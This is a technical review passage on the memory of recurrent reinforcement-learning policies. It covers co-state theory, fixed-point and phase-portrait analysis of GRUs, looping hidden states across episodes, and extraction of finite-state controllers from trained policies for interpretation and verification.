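In continuous control, such as steering a robot, the best action may depend on only part of the belief. Leeftink, Hinne and van Gerven argue this in *Hidden States as Value Gradients* using Pontryagin's minimum principle, a control theory result about the best path through a sequence of states. The principle is stated in terms of minimizing costs instead of maximizing rewards.

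1. The value V(x) is the lowest total future cost from state x. Its gradient shows how much that cost would change if each part of the state shifted slightly.
2. Along an optimal path, the minimum principle attaches a second vector λ, the co-state, to the state. Where V is smooth, λ equals the gradient of V.
3. The best action minimizes its own cost plus λ times the change it causes in the state. If actions affect the state linearly through a matrix g, and an action u costs ½uᵀRu for some matrix R, the best action is −R⁻¹gᵀλ. A linear readout can compute it from λ when g does not change with the state.
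4. The co-state's own update is affine, which means that the new λ is a matrix times the old λ, plus a vector. Neither the matrix nor the vector depends on λ.
5. A recurrent cell with the update $h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + b_t$, where $A_t$ and $b_t$ depend on the observation and action but not on h, has the same form. Its hidden state can therefore carry the co-state.

Suppose an agent controls the velocity u of an object at position x and incurs a cost of ½x² + ½u² per unit of time. The lowest future cost is V = ½x², so the co-state, dV/dx, is x. At x = 3, the co-state is 3 and the best action is −3. If the position cost quadruples to 2x², V becomes x². At x = 3, the co-state is then 6 and the best action is −6, even though the agent's belief about its position is the same.

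Leeftink and colleagues prove the exact match for an agent that observes the full state. With noisy observations, they prove it for linear systems with quadratic costs and Gaussian noise, where the co-state is a matrix of costs times the best estimate of the state. For other systems, they rely on a local linear approximation. The theory also requires the memory to start at the value gradient, while actual policies start from zeros.

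Standard GRUs and LSTMs are not in this class, because their gates and candidate values depend on the old hidden state. Simplified versions called minGRU and minLSTM are in the class, because they compute both from the current input only. Linear recurrent units and state-space models also belong to it.

The hand-built GRU unit that solves the T-maze has no recurrent weights, so its update is also affine. A latch's update is not affine, because it depends on the tanh of the latch's own content.

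### Whether reward produces this code

Leeftink and colleagues tested whether training by reward leads a network to store the co-state. They trained recurrent PPO agents to bring an oscillating system to rest while observing only one of its two variables. They then numerically computed 500 optimal paths, with the true co-state at each step, and measured how much of the co-state's variance a linear function of the hidden state could explain.

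The co-state is closely tied to the state, so a memory that only tracked the state would also score well. A linear function of the true state explained 87% of the co-state's variance on the optimal paths. The researchers recomputed this share for the states that each policy visited and used it as a ceiling to compare the hidden state with. They repeated the test with an added training loss, which trains a linear function of the policy's hidden state to match the critic's estimate of the value gradient. The critic is the part of the agent that estimates future reward. The table gives the share of variance explained, with the difference from the ceiling in brackets.

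| Cell | Reward only | With the added loss |
|---|---|---|
| GRU | 0.870 (+0.003) | 0.950 (+0.088) |
| LSTM | 0.727 (−0.140) | 0.932 (+0.066) |
| minGRU | 0.885 (+0.024) | 0.915 (+0.055) |
| minLSTM | 0.864 (+0.003) | 0.920 (+0.060) |
| Linear recurrent unit | 0.865 (+0.008) | 0.867 (+0.033) |
| S6, the layer used in Mamba | 0.909 (+0.049) | 0.920 (+0.060) |

The training objective mattered more than the form of the update. When trained on reward alone, only S6 scored clearly above the ceiling, and the LSTM scored far below it. With the added loss, every cell except the linear recurrent unit scored clearly above the ceiling, and the standard GRU, which is outside the exact class, scored highest.

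A score above the ceiling means that the network has already computed part of the nonlinear map from state and time to co-state, and stores the result in a form that a linear readout can use. It does not mean that the memory contains information missing from the state, because the state and time determine the co-state.

The loss also raised returns. On a simulated running task with velocities hidden, a GRU policy did better at every strength of the loss tested. On two simulated humanoid robots, the loss improved the average return of the GRU, LSTM and S6 policies. It also removed a long-term instability in the GRU's training on one robot, while S6 gained only slightly. These gains do not show that the policies work by storing the co-state, because an added target can also help by giving the memory a stronger training signal, as prediction did for Kuo and colleagues' agents.

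### Where the accounts agree, and what depends on gates

When the history determines the state, the belief and the task's state are the same. In the linear-quadratic case, the co-state is a weighted version of the belief's average. Leeftink and colleagues describe the belief and co-state accounts as nested, with the belief covering everything the memory could use and the co-state covering what the current action requires. In Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst's networks, information about irrelevant variables falls, which fits this idea because a variable that never affects future cost has a value gradient of zero.

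The accounts conflict over what a policy has to remember. In the corridor of the T-maze, the value is the same whichever side the goal is on, so a memory that stored only the state's present effect on value would discard the cue, which the agent needs later. The same problem arises in parity, where the value does not depend on the state until the last choice. The co-state theory assumes smooth, continuous control and is not meant to cover such tasks.

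The accounts also make different predictions when the reward changes. Quadrupling the penalty on position error leaves the belief unchanged but doubles the co-state in the example above. Training policies on the same system with different penalties would show which one the hidden state follows.

Much of the evidence is about recurrence in general rather than gates. Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst compared only gated cells, so their results don't show which effects come from gates and which from recurrence. In Allchin's supervised tests, the GRU tracked states that a network with a fixed window of observations could not, but when the LSTM and GRU learned from reward, they failed on nearly the same automata. Leeftink and colleagues compared gated and ungated cells more directly. When all were trained on reward alone, the ungated linear unit encoded the co-state about as well as the GRU and much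 better than the LSTM.

Gates can still affect how the memory changes. When the tiger can move, the right size of a memory update depends on what the agent already believes. A standard GRU's gates can respond to those beliefs, but a minGRU's gates cannot because they depend only on the current input. Comparing a GRU with a minGRU of the same size, on a task where the environment's hidden state changes unpredictably, would test whether training on reward leads the GRU to use this ability.

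## How the hidden state moves while the policy acts

A trained network's weights stay fixed while the policy acts, so the current hidden state and observation determine the next hidden state. (For an LSTM, "hidden state" here includes the cell state.) Researchers can therefore study the network as a dynamical system, a rule that updates a state at each step, and ask where the state settles, cycles or drifts.

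### Fixed points and the directions around them

The standard procedure searches for states that the update leaves unchanged. It dates from a 2013 paper by David Sussillo and Omri Barak, and *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024) follows it.

1. Choose an input x and hold it constant.
2. Run the network on its task and record the hidden states it visits, as starting points for the search.
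3. Keep the weights frozen and adjust each hidden state h to reduce q, the average squared change that one update F would make to its N units.
4. At each state found, compute the Jacobian and its eigenvalues.

$$q(h) = \frac{1}{N}\lVert h - F(h, x)\rVert^2$$

A state with q = 0 is a fixed point. A state with a very small q is a slow point, near which the hidden state moves slowly. The eigenvalues at these points show which small nudges persist, as with the slow modes of random networks. A complex eigenvalue adds rotation. If its size is 0.99 and its angle is 18 degrees, the nudge shrinks by 1% per step and completes a turn every 20 steps.

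A network's fixed points depend on its input. *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019) set the input to zero for an LSTM trained with supervision to classify reviews. The fixed points lay approximately along a line, and the network could add up evidence by moving its hidden state along that line. *Association-sensory spatiotemporal hierarchy and functional gradient-regularised recurrent neural network* (2025) instead held constant the input that tells the network which task condition applies. For a policy in Bakker's T-maze, the natural input to hold constant is the corridor observation 101, because the policy never observes a vector of zeros.

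The method relies on a theorem that a nonlinear system near a fixed point behaves qualitatively like its linear approximation if no eigenvalue has a magnitude of exactly 1. Directions that store memory nearly violate this condition. *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems* (2021) notes the problem but says it has caused little trouble in practice.

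### Reading a phase portrait

A graph can show the whole system for a single unit. It plots the change Δh that one update makes against the unit's value h, with a separate curve for each input. The value rises where the curve is above zero and falls where it is below. Each point where a curve crosses zero is a fixed point for that input.

The one-unit GRU that solves the T-maze has no recurrent weights, so its plots of Δh against h are straight lines, Δh = z(h̃ − h). Each line crosses zero at the candidate h̃ and has slope −z, where z is the update gate.

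| Observation | Change in one step | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Cue 011 | 0.993 × (0.96 − h) | jumps to about 0.96 from anywhere |
| Cue 110 | 0.993 × (−0.96 − h) | jumps to about −0.96 from anywhere |
| Corridor or junction | −0.007 × h | barely moves, drifts towards 0 |

The corridor line lies almost on the horizontal axis, so every value is nearly a fixed point and the unit can hold a cue. The only exact fixed point is 0, and the unit would eventually reach it and lose the cue.

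With half-open gates, the latch's phase portrait is the curve Δw = ½(tanh(2w) − w), which crosses zero at the three fixed points, −0.957, 0 and 0.957. Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025), in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, derive that a fixed point is stable if the slope of the curve there lies between −2 and 0. This is equivalent to requiring the slope of the update to lie between −1 and 1, because subtracting w lowers every slope by 1. The latch's curve has a slope of −0.42 at the outer fixed points, which are stable, and +0.5 at the middle one, which is unstable.

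If the slope is below −2, each update overshoots the fixed point by more than the previous error. This happens in the GRU unit that swaps "left" and "right" when a rune is in view. While the rune stays in view, the unit's slope at 0 is about −5, and its value keeps alternating between 0.99 and −0.99.

The portrait also shows how an input overwrites a latch. Increasing a constant c inside the tanh raises the curve until, at c ≈ 0.53, the left and middle crossings merge and vanish. Just above that value, the curve still passes very close to zero, which leaves a slow point where the state changes little at each step. As a result, a latch that starts at −0.957 takes about 50 steps to change sign with c = 0.55, but two with c = 2.

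### What one and two GRU units can do

Jordan and colleagues analysed GRUs without input and treated time as continuous. They proved that a single unit has one, two or three fixed points. If there is one, the state settles there wherever it starts. If there are three, the state settles at one of two stable points, which have an unstable point between them. Two is the boundary case, with one stable point and one that attracts the state from one side only. A single unit cannot oscillate in continuous time, but the rune unit can because a real GRU updates in discrete steps.

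Two units acting as independent latches have nine fixed points, four of them stable, so they work like a machine with four states. With the reset gates in use, Jordan and colleagues found two-unit networks with up to eleven fixed points, five of them stable. They identified these arrangements by hand and do not claim the list is complete.

Two units can also produce a limit cycle, a closed loop of states to which nearby trajectories return. Jordan and colleagues let the recurrent weights rotate the state by an angle α and multiply it by 3, a factor that half-open reset gates reduce to 1.5. In continuous time, the state spirals inwards to rest if 1.5 cos α is below 1, or α is above about 48 degrees. Below that angle, it spirals outwards until the tanh limits its growth, forming a loop. At still smaller angles, four stable fixed points replace the loop. Raising the bias of the reset gates slowed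 the oscillations on average.

Jordan and colleagues leave the update gate out of their analysis because in continuous time it changes only the speed of movement, not the fixed points. In a discrete-time GRU, it can also determine whether the state settles. For example, with a rotation of 60 degrees, the continuous system settles, and so does the discrete GRU when the update gate z is 0.01. When z is 0.5, a small perturbation grows by 9% per step and the state keeps circling.

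GRUs with one or two units could not store a continuous quantity perfectly. Storing a heading, for example, requires a ring of fixed points, one for each direction. Jordan and colleagues trained two-unit GRUs with supervision to forecast a system with such a ring, but each attempt produced a few separate fixed points instead. Larger networks, up to 16 units, approximated the ring better. A line of fixed points, which could hold a running total, was possible only approximately and over a short range.

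These structures affect how well a memory generalizes. In another supervised test, a two-unit GRU read ten numbers and had to report whether the first three were all 1 or all −1. The other seven were random noise. With a noise variance of 1, the trained network had two stable fixed points, one for each answer. With a variance of 2.5, it used a limit cycle, and the answer depended on where the state was in the loop at the tenth step.

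Both networks made almost no errors on the test sequences. However, Jordan and colleagues expect only the network with two fixed points to handle longer sequences, because the other network's state keeps moving around the loop. A policy trained by reward in corridors of a single length could have the same weakness. This could be one reason Shchendrigin and colleagues' LSTM collapsed in longer corridors, but nobody has examined that network's dynamics.

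### Portraits of animal and human choices

Ji-An and colleagues used phase portraits to study how animals and people learn from reward. They trained each GRU to predict one subject's next choice from recorded choices, rather than to maximize reward. Each network is therefore a model of one monkey, rat, mouse or person.

In the simplest task, a subject repeatedly chooses between two options. One is rewarded more often, and which one that is switches without warning. The network receives the last choice and its outcome. For a one-unit network, Ji-An and colleagues plotted the change in preference against the current preference, where preference is the log-odds of choosing one option over the other. Each combination of choice and outcome has its own curve.

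Two classical strategies illustrate what such a plot can reveal. A Bayesian agent tracks the probability that the left option is currently better. A model-free agent moves its estimate of an option's value a fixed fraction of the way towards the latest reward, here 30%. In this example, the better option gives a reward on 80% of trials, the other on 20%, and the two swap with a probability of 2.5% per trial. The table gives the change in preference after the agent chooses left, with preference measured from −1 (right) to 1 (left).

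| Preference before | Bayesian, reward | Bayesian, no reward | Model-free, reward | Model-free, no reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.93 | +0.22 | 0.00 | +0.58 | +0.28 |
| 0 | +0.57 | −0.57 | +0.30 | 0.00 |
| 0.93 | 0.00 | −0.22 | +0.02 | −0.28 |

For the Bayesian agent, a missing reward on the left is as informative as a reward on the right, so it moves the preference towards the right. In the model-free agent, a missing reward moves the preference towards 0, which is indifference. The model-free agent's preference changes most when a reward contradicts a strong preference, whereas the Bayesian agent's preference then changes less than it would from indifference.

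The network fitted to one monkey resembled the model-free agent on all these points. Its curves also bent, which means the monkey's learning rate depended on its current preference, a feature none of the classical models had. In a two-unit network fitted to a monkey, the value of an unrewarded option drifted towards the other option's value instead of towards zero. When Ji-An and colleagues added this rule to a classical model, that model predicted choices nearly as well as the two-unit network.

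Across the animal data sets, the small GRUs predicted choices better than every classical model with the same number of changing variables, and networks of one to four units were enough. For the one-unit networks, Ji-An and colleagues used a GRU variant with separate recurrent weights for each input. Networks with 5 to 20 units predicted human choices best, although those with two to four still beat the classical models of equal size. A network fitted directly to one animal needed 500 to 3,000 trials to overtake the classical models.

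### The same portraits for an agent trained by reward

Ji-An and colleagues also trained 48-unit LSTM agents with A2C. In this two-stage task, each of two actions leads to its own second state 80% of the time and to the other one 20% of the time. One second state gives a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%. These probabilities swap with a 2.5% chance on each trial, so the agent has to track the swaps in its memory. The agents earned an average reward of 0.64 per trial, compared with 0.5 for chance and 0.68 for an agent that always knows the correct action.

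Earlier researchers had interpreted the behaviour of such agents as model-based reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns the value of each second state and works out which action is likely to lead to it. The portrait instead resembled that of a Bayesian agent with a single variable, and differed from those of animals doing the same task.

The LSTM agent did not match the Bayesian model exactly. In the Bayesian model, a given preference and input always produce the same change, but in the LSTM agent they could produce a range of changes, which appeared as parallel curves. Ji-An and colleagues attribute this range to traces of the input history in the agent's memory. This fits the finding by Kuo and colleagues that several hidden states can correspond to one belief.

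The portrait plots the agent's action preferences, not its units, so it identifies the strategy without showing how the LSTM's gates carry it out.

### Closed loops across episodes

A policy's actions change what it observes next, so holding its input constant is artificial. Li and colleagues therefore treated the policy and its environment as one system, whose state combines the hidden state with the environment's state.

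When an episode ends, the agent returns to the start of the same maze or game level but keeps its memory, so it can use what it has learned. The mazes were 10 × 10 grids with randomly placed obstacles, and the agent saw only the 3 × 3 squares around it. The games came from Procgen, a benchmark that generates new levels automatically. The policies used either an ungated recurrent network, a GRU or Mamba. Li and colleagues trained them with PPO or with evolution strategies, which test random variations of the weights and shift the weights towards the variations that score better.

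Once a policy had found a reliable route, its hidden state traced the same closed loop in every episode. Li and colleagues saw this in two-dimensional plots, which can make an open path look closed, so they also checked the full hidden state. After one loop, it was within about 0.00001 of where it had started.

To measure stability, they ran each policy twice from almost identical states and tracked the distance δ between the two runs:

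$$\lambda = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \ln \frac{\delta_{k+1}}{\delta_k}$$

λ is approximately the average growth rate of the distance per step. The runs converge if λ is negative and drift apart if it is positive. Over K = 1,000 steps, λ clustered below zero for trained policies and was above zero for networks with random weights. Li and colleagues report these distributions for GRU policies in mazes and for GRU and Mamba policies in the game Jumper, but not for the plain recurrent network.

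A negative λ is only weak evidence of loops, because a unit that simply leaks with a retention factor of 0.99 also has a negative λ (ln 0.99, or about −0.01). The positive values for random networks may not come from the networks' own dynamics. Can and colleagues' analysis implies that a large random GRU with ordinary weights and half-open gates returns to rest after a nudge. In Li and colleagues' test, however, a nudge may change an action, and the two runs then drift apart because they see different parts of the maze.

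When Li and colleagues disturbed the hidden state with random noise, it usually returned to its loop soon, but in the games Bossfight and Bigfish it often wandered for much longer. They point out that moving enemies or fish dominate what the agent sees in these games, so its observations repeat less regularly.

### Whether resets alone explain the loops

The resets could be causing the loops. If the agent walks the same route in every episode, its observations repeat with a fixed period, and any network that gradually forgets its past will start to repeat as well. For example, if a leaking unit keeps 90% of its value per step and an episode lasts 20 steps, a difference in the starting value shrinks to 12% of its original size after one episode and to less than 0.003% after five. The unit then follows the same loop whatever its starting value, even without training.

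Li and colleagues' explanation is close to this objection. They describe the observations as a "periodically kicked drive", a regular push on a system in which the effects of disturbances fade. They prove that if every update shrinks distances within some region and the state stays in that region, periodic input leads to exactly one loop there. Their evidence that updates shrink distances is weaker, because they checked this on a GRU policy but the formula they give is for an ungated unit and leaves out the input.

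Li and colleagues address the objection that a loop in a real episode also has to sustain itself, because the policy's actions must produce the observations that drive the loop. They recorded the observations from one successful episode and replayed them repeatedly to a GRU policy, starting from 100,000 random hidden states. Most of the resulting loops were what they call "ghost orbits", which are stable under the replayed observations but produce the wrong actions. Some loops produced the right actions, but they found these only in trained networks.

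That comparison shows that training matched the loop to the task, which any successful policy requires. It does not refute the objection, since a random network would not be expected to choose the actions of a successful route. The number of loops is more informative. A network that forgot everything would end in the same loop from every starting state, because the observations were identical, but the trained GRU had many loops. Its memory therefore held something that the current observations did not determine, as a latch does when it stays at either of two values under the same input.

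A more direct test would make the resets irregular, for example by delaying each one by a random number of steps. If the loop only reflected the timing of the resets, it should break up, whereas a memory of the route should persist through the delay and still guide the agent's next attempt.

### Loops that match the route

Li and colleagues then compared the loops with the agent's behaviour. They represented each loop by its average hidden state, and each route through a maze by an image that is brightest along the path, so that similar routes give similar images. They used canonical correlation analysis to find pairs of directions, one in the images and one in the hidden states, along which the two are most strongly correlated. The correlation exceeded 0.7 for each of the ten strongest pairs. Distances between loops also correlated with distances between routes, at 0.95 for a Mamba policy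 in mazes, 0.85 for a Mamba policy in Jumper and 0.75 for a GRU policy in Jumper.

The control used random hidden states, adjusted so that the readout would choose the same actions. The correlation fell sharply after the first three pairs of directions. However, these states were not computed from the observations. An untrained GRU given the same observations would be a stricter control, because similar routes produce similar observations, and even an untrained GRU can preserve that similarity in its hidden state.

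Interventions give stronger evidence that the policy uses the part of its memory that correlates with the route. A GRU policy in a new maze typically needed about 250 steps to settle on a good route. When Li and colleagues gave it the hidden state from a loop it had already reached, it needed about 50. It still needed about 50 when they kept only the directions most correlated with the route and replaced everything else with noise. When they replaced only those directions, it again needed about 250.

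The loops do not require gates, since they also appeared in the plain recurrent networks on the same games. Li and colleagues found loops of similar shape in all three architectures on the same level.

Episodes that repeat are a special case, and Li and colleagues expect that in continuous tasks a policy's hidden state may instead settle at fixed points or move chaotically. In *Emergent behavior and neural dynamics in artificial agents tracking turbulent plumes* (2021), recurrent agents learned to follow a smell through shifting air, and their hidden activity fell into two distinct regimes that corresponded to different behaviours.

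Rhythms can also come from the task. *Emergent time-keeping mechanisms in a deep reinforcement learning agent* (2025) trained an agent with a 256-unit LSTM to produce a time interval, and its hidden state oscillated at frequencies that matched the target of four steps. Deverett and colleagues trained an LSTM agent to reproduce intervals of different lengths, and its cell state instead rose and fell like a counter. An oscillation suits a fixed interval, whereas a variable one requires storing how much time has passed.

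## Turning a recurrent policy into a finite-state machine

A GRU with two independent latches has four stable states, so a list of four entries can describe what it remembers. A whole policy may also reduce to a short list of states. If the hidden states it visits fall into a few groups, and the current group and the next observation determine the next group, the network can be replaced by a table of transitions, called a finite-state machine. Several teams have extracted one from a trained recurrent policy.

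### A Moore machine for the T-maze

A Moore machine has a finite set of states, a starting state, and finite sets of observations and actions. A transition function δ gives the next state, and a policy π assigns one action to each state:

$$s_t = \delta(s_{t-1}, o_t), \qquad a_t = \pi(s_t)$$

A finite-state machine runs the same loop as a recurrent policy, but with a finite list of states in place of the vector h. Five states are enough for Bakker's T-maze if the observation 011 means the goal is to the north.

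| State | Action | On 011 | On 110 | On 101 (corridor) | On 010 (junction) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | Walk-N | Walk-S | | |
| Walk-N | forward | | | Walk-N | Turn-N |
| Walk-S | forward | | | Walk-S | Turn-S |
| Turn-N | north | | | | |
| Turn-S | south | | | | |

The blank cells are combinations that never occur, because the agent sees a cue only on the first step and a turn ends the episode. In the one-unit GRU that solves this maze, the hidden state falls from about 0.96 to 0.68 over 50 corridor steps, and the machine represents all of those values as one state, Walk-N.

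In a Mealy machine, the other standard type, the action depends on both the state and the current observation. *Emergent Neural Automaton Policies* (2026) builds robot policies around a learned Mealy machine, partly because this type is more compact. The T-maze needs only two Mealy states, "north" and "south", because the junction observation indicates when to turn. State counts for the two types are therefore not directly comparable.

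### Quantized bottleneck insertion

In *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018) turned trained GRU policies into Moore machines by quantizing their memory into discrete codes.

1. Train the policy, run it, and record its hidden states and the features that its input layers compute from each observation.
2. Train two autoencoders, one on the features and one on the hidden states. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. Here the compressed code has B units, each of which can only be −1, 0 or 1.
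3. Insert the autoencoders into the policy, one between the input layers and the GRU and the other on the loop that carries the hidden state to the next step. The GRU then works only with reconstructions from discrete codes.
4. If the score drops, fine-tune the modified network to reproduce the original network's action probabilities.
5. Run the modified network and tabulate each memory code, observation code, next memory code and action. Each distinct memory code is a state.
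6. Minimise the machine by merging states that lead to the same actions whatever observations follow, and merging observations that cause the same transitions.

Rounding to three levels has a slope of zero almost everywhere, which would block gradients during training. Koul and colleagues therefore ignore the rounding when they compute gradients, a method called the straight-through estimator. They also replace tanh in the code layer with 1.5 tanh(x) + 0.5 tanh(−3x). This function's slope at zero is 1.5 − 1.5 = 0, so a unit can settle at the middle level more easily.

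A code of B units can take 3^B values, which is 81 for four units and about 3 × 10³⁰ for 64. With 64 units, a policy visits only a tiny fraction of these values.

### Tasks with known machines

Koul and colleagues first used tasks for which they knew the smallest correct machine. They trained the GRUs on these tasks to imitate an optimal policy instead of training them with reward. In Mode Counter, the environment moves between four hidden modes, and the agent must name the current one at each step. The three versions of the task differ in what the agent needs to identify the mode.

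| Version | What the agent needs | States before minimising | States after | Observations after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amnesia | the current observation only | 6–7 | 4 | 4 |
| Blind | memory only | 12–13 | 10 | 1 |
| Tracker | both | 23–91 | 10 | 4 |

The extracted machines matched the known ones in every setting except Tracker with the smallest codes, where accuracy was 98% and the minimal machine had 50 states instead of 10. For Blind, the paper lists a machine with 5 states before minimising and 10 after, which must be a misprint, since minimising cannot add states.

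The Tomita grammars, seven standard sets of binary strings that a network must learn to accept or reject, gave a similar result. With a 16-unit code, six of the seven machines shrank to the known smallest machine for their grammar, which had two to five states. With an 8-unit code, accuracy on the fifth grammar fell to 96%, and its machine had 115 states instead of 4. A large extracted machine can therefore result from small rounding errors rather than a complicated memory.

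The method had trouble with the fifth and sixth grammars, the only two of the seven that are permutation automata. Allchin's reward-trained GRUs usually failed to learn the hidden state of this kind of automaton, in which later input never corrects a wrong state.

### Six Atari games

Koul and colleagues then applied the method to 32-unit GRU policies they had trained with the reinforcement learning algorithm A3C. The ranges cover four combinations of code sizes.

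| Game | Score of the GRU | Score of the machine | States before minimising | States after | Observations after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 21 | 373–383 | 3–4 | 10–12 |
| Freeway | 21 | 21 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bowling | 60 | 60 | 26–49 | 24–33 | 1 |
| Boxing | 100 | 97–100 | 1,173–2,621 | 13–14 | 79–119 |
| Breakout | 773 | 377–423 | 1,583–1,898 | 8–11 | 27–30 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 1,040–1,430 | 1,495–1,931 | 6–12 | 27–35 |

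The discrete policy lost about half the score in Breakout and 21–43% in Space Invaders. Koul and colleagues traced the loss to rare situations that the autoencoders reconstructed badly. In Breakout, the player has to press "fire" after clearing the first board. The discrete policy never did, so the game timed out.

The Freeway machine always moves up. The Bowling machine plays an opening sequence of actions and then repeats a loop. Neither machine's actions depend on the screen. In the Pong machine, each observation leads to the same state whatever the previous state was, so Koul and colleagues concluded that the policy does not need memory.

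The Pong conclusion is weaker than it looks. Before minimisation, the machine had about 380 states and about as many observations, so most observations probably occurred in only one state. That leaves the transition table almost entirely blank, and the minimiser can fill the blanks in whatever way gives the fewest states.

In the T-maze machine, for example, Start and Walk-N have no filled cells in common, so a minimiser can merge them. The smaller machine behaves identically in every possible episode, but it uses the same state for an agent that has seen nothing and one that has seen the northern cue.

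### Keeping the decision points

In *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (2021), Danesh, Koul and colleagues reported that they could not interpret minimal machines. One state of the minimal Pong machine, for instance, received frames that look quite different to a person. They therefore started from the unminimised machine and simplified only its diagram.

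- A run of states with only one way forward becomes a single arrow, labelled with its length.
- A loop that the policy passes through a fixed number of times becomes part of such a run.
- Parallel arrows between the same two states become one arrow.
- The periods at the beginning and end of a game when actions have no effect become one arrow each, after a person marks where they are.

The remaining states are decision points, where the next state depends on the observation. In a T-maze with a corridor of fixed length, only Start would remain, because everything after the cue follows a fixed sequence. Minimising the machine can merge this one decision point with another state.

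To find what drives a decision, Danesh and colleagues take two observations, o and o′, that lead down different branches. They compare them using a code unit's value f just before rounding. Their differential attention adapts an existing method called integrated gradients, which credits input i with

$$A_i = (o_i - o'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial o_i}\big(o' + \alpha(o - o')\big)\,d\alpha$$

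The credits add up to f(o) − f(o′). Suppose f = 3x₁ + 2x₂, with o = (1, 1) and o′ = (1, 0). The first input gets no credit despite its larger weight, because it is the same in both observations, and the second gets 2. Because the integral covers the whole path between the observations, it can still credit an input when a saturated unit makes the plain gradient close to zero.

Attention still cannot show that a decision is useful, so Danesh and colleagues tested each decision point by functional pruning. They removed its branches one at a time, starting with the least used, and redirected the machine to the most used branch. They kept a removal if the score fell by no more than a set tolerance. Unlike the diagram changes, pruning can alter behaviour.

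The GRU policies were trained with A3C on seven deterministic Atari games and three control tasks with random variation. The table gives results for the smaller of two code sizes.

| Task | States | Decision points | After pruning | In the minimal machine | Score before and after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowling | 608 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 60, 60 |
| Boxing | 1,274 | 0 | 0 | 19 | 100, 100 |
| Breakout | 2,479 | 4 | 0 | 8 | 404, 404 |
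| Ms. Pac-Man | 728 | 43 | 0 | 21 | 3,060, 3,060 |
| Pong | 383 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 21, 21 |
| Seaquest | 2,167 | 46 | 0 | 16 | 2,580, 2,580 |
| Space Invaders | 1,700 | 102 | 0 | 30 | 1,820, 1,820 |
| Acrobot | 12 | 9 | 2 | 3 | −77.1, −80.7 |
| CartPole | 7 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 500, 500 |
| Lunar Lander | 1,426 | 195 | 184 | 41 | 180.4, 172.2 |

Removing every decision point from the Atari machines did not lower their scores, and it left each machine with a fixed sequence of actions that ignores the screen. In Pong with the larger codes, one decision point chose among three loops at the start of each round, based on tiny differences in the ball's starting position between odd and even rounds. One loop was enough to win every point. Policies trained with R2D2, a stronger algorithm, scored much higher on four of the seven games, but pruning also reduced their machines to fixed sequences.

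In a deterministic game, the frame and the step number carry much the same information. This would explain why Koul and colleagues could describe a Pong policy as using observations without memory, while the pruned Pong machine uses memory without observations. Both score 21. Neither machine shows what the GRU would do if the ball moved unexpectedly, but testing the GRU with a displaced ball could.

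Danesh and colleagues also applied the method to Atari games with random variation. Different episodes passed through largely separate sets of states, and the machines were hard to analyse. The researchers suggest that either the method is inadequate or the policy stores many separate action sequences and follows whichever is closest.

The machines from the control tasks were easier to read. The pruned CartPole machine keeps pushing left until the pole's velocity turns positive, then pushes right. The Acrobot machine alternates between two torques to swing the arm higher. But these agents observe velocities directly, so the tasks hardly require memory. In Lunar Lander, pruning removed only 11 of 195 decision points.

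### Controllers that a program can check

A finite machine also makes formal verification practical. In *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints*, Carr, Jansen and Topcu (2020) adapted bottleneck insertion to extract a finite-state controller, a machine that can choose actions at random with set probabilities. Combining the controller with a known model of the task gives a Markov chain, a system that moves between states with fixed probabilities. A model checker can then calculate whether the chain meets a requirement, such as reaching a target with a probability of at least 0.9. If the chain fails, the checker's counterexamples help decide whether to use a larger code or train the policy further.

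Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, scaled this up with policies trained by reward. They train a 32-unit LSTM with PPO, record about a million steps of its observations and actions, and fit a stochastic Mealy controller to them. The controller has memory nodes n. On observation z, it takes action a with probability δ(a | n, z) and moves to node n′ with probability η(n′ | n, z). Its exact value in state s, where the agent observes z, satisfies

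$$V(s,n) = \sum_a \delta(a \mid n,z)\Big[R(s,a) + \sum_{s',n'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,\eta(n' \mid n,z)\,V(s',n')\Big]$$

Suppose a two-node T-maze controller has a 1% chance of switching nodes at each of ten corridor steps. The equation gives a 90.9% chance of a correct turn and an expected reward of 3.62. An estimate from 500 simulated episodes would have a standard error of about 0.05.

Hudák and colleagues compare two ways of fitting the controller. Alergia, an existing algorithm, arranges the recorded sequences in a tree and merges points whose futures are statistically indistinguishable. Their own method, SIG, trains a new network whose memory is always one of a fixed number of nodes. This avoids the 3^B growth of Koul and colleagues' codes and allows random memory updates. The table compares both with SAYNT, a solver that uses the full model of the task. Higher values are better, and node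 counts are in brackets.

| Task | States in the model | SAYNT | LSTM, simulated | Alergia, verified | SIG, verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| maze-10 | 4,800 | 8.59 | 8.86 | 8.52 (20) | 8.54 (3) |
| rocks-16 | 11,000 | −36.91 | −48.17 | −51.49 (6) | −48.70 (3) |
| network-3-8-20 | 17,000 | −10.45 | −7.36 | −8.07 (5) | −7.70 (3) |
| network-5-10-8 | 117,000 | −16.12 | −12.56 | −13.76 (11) | −12.71 (3) |
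| intercept-16 | 130,000 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.98 (6) | 0.99 (3) |
| evade-n17 | 314,000 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.85 (4) | 0.84 (3) |
| drone-2-8-1 | 520,000 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.58 (5) | 0.58 (3) |

The SIG controllers come within 5% of the LSTM's simulated value on every task and beat SAYNT on the five largest. But Hudák and colleagues capped SIG at three nodes on these tasks, so the method did not find that size itself. Some of the tasks may also need little memory. Evade-n17 has 158,000 observations for 314,000 states, so each observation matches only about two states on average.

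Neither method uses the LSTM's hidden state. Three nodes are enough for a controller to act almost as well as the LSTM, but that doesn't mean the LSTM stores only three things. Koul and colleagues' codes are closer to the network's own memory because they come from its hidden states.

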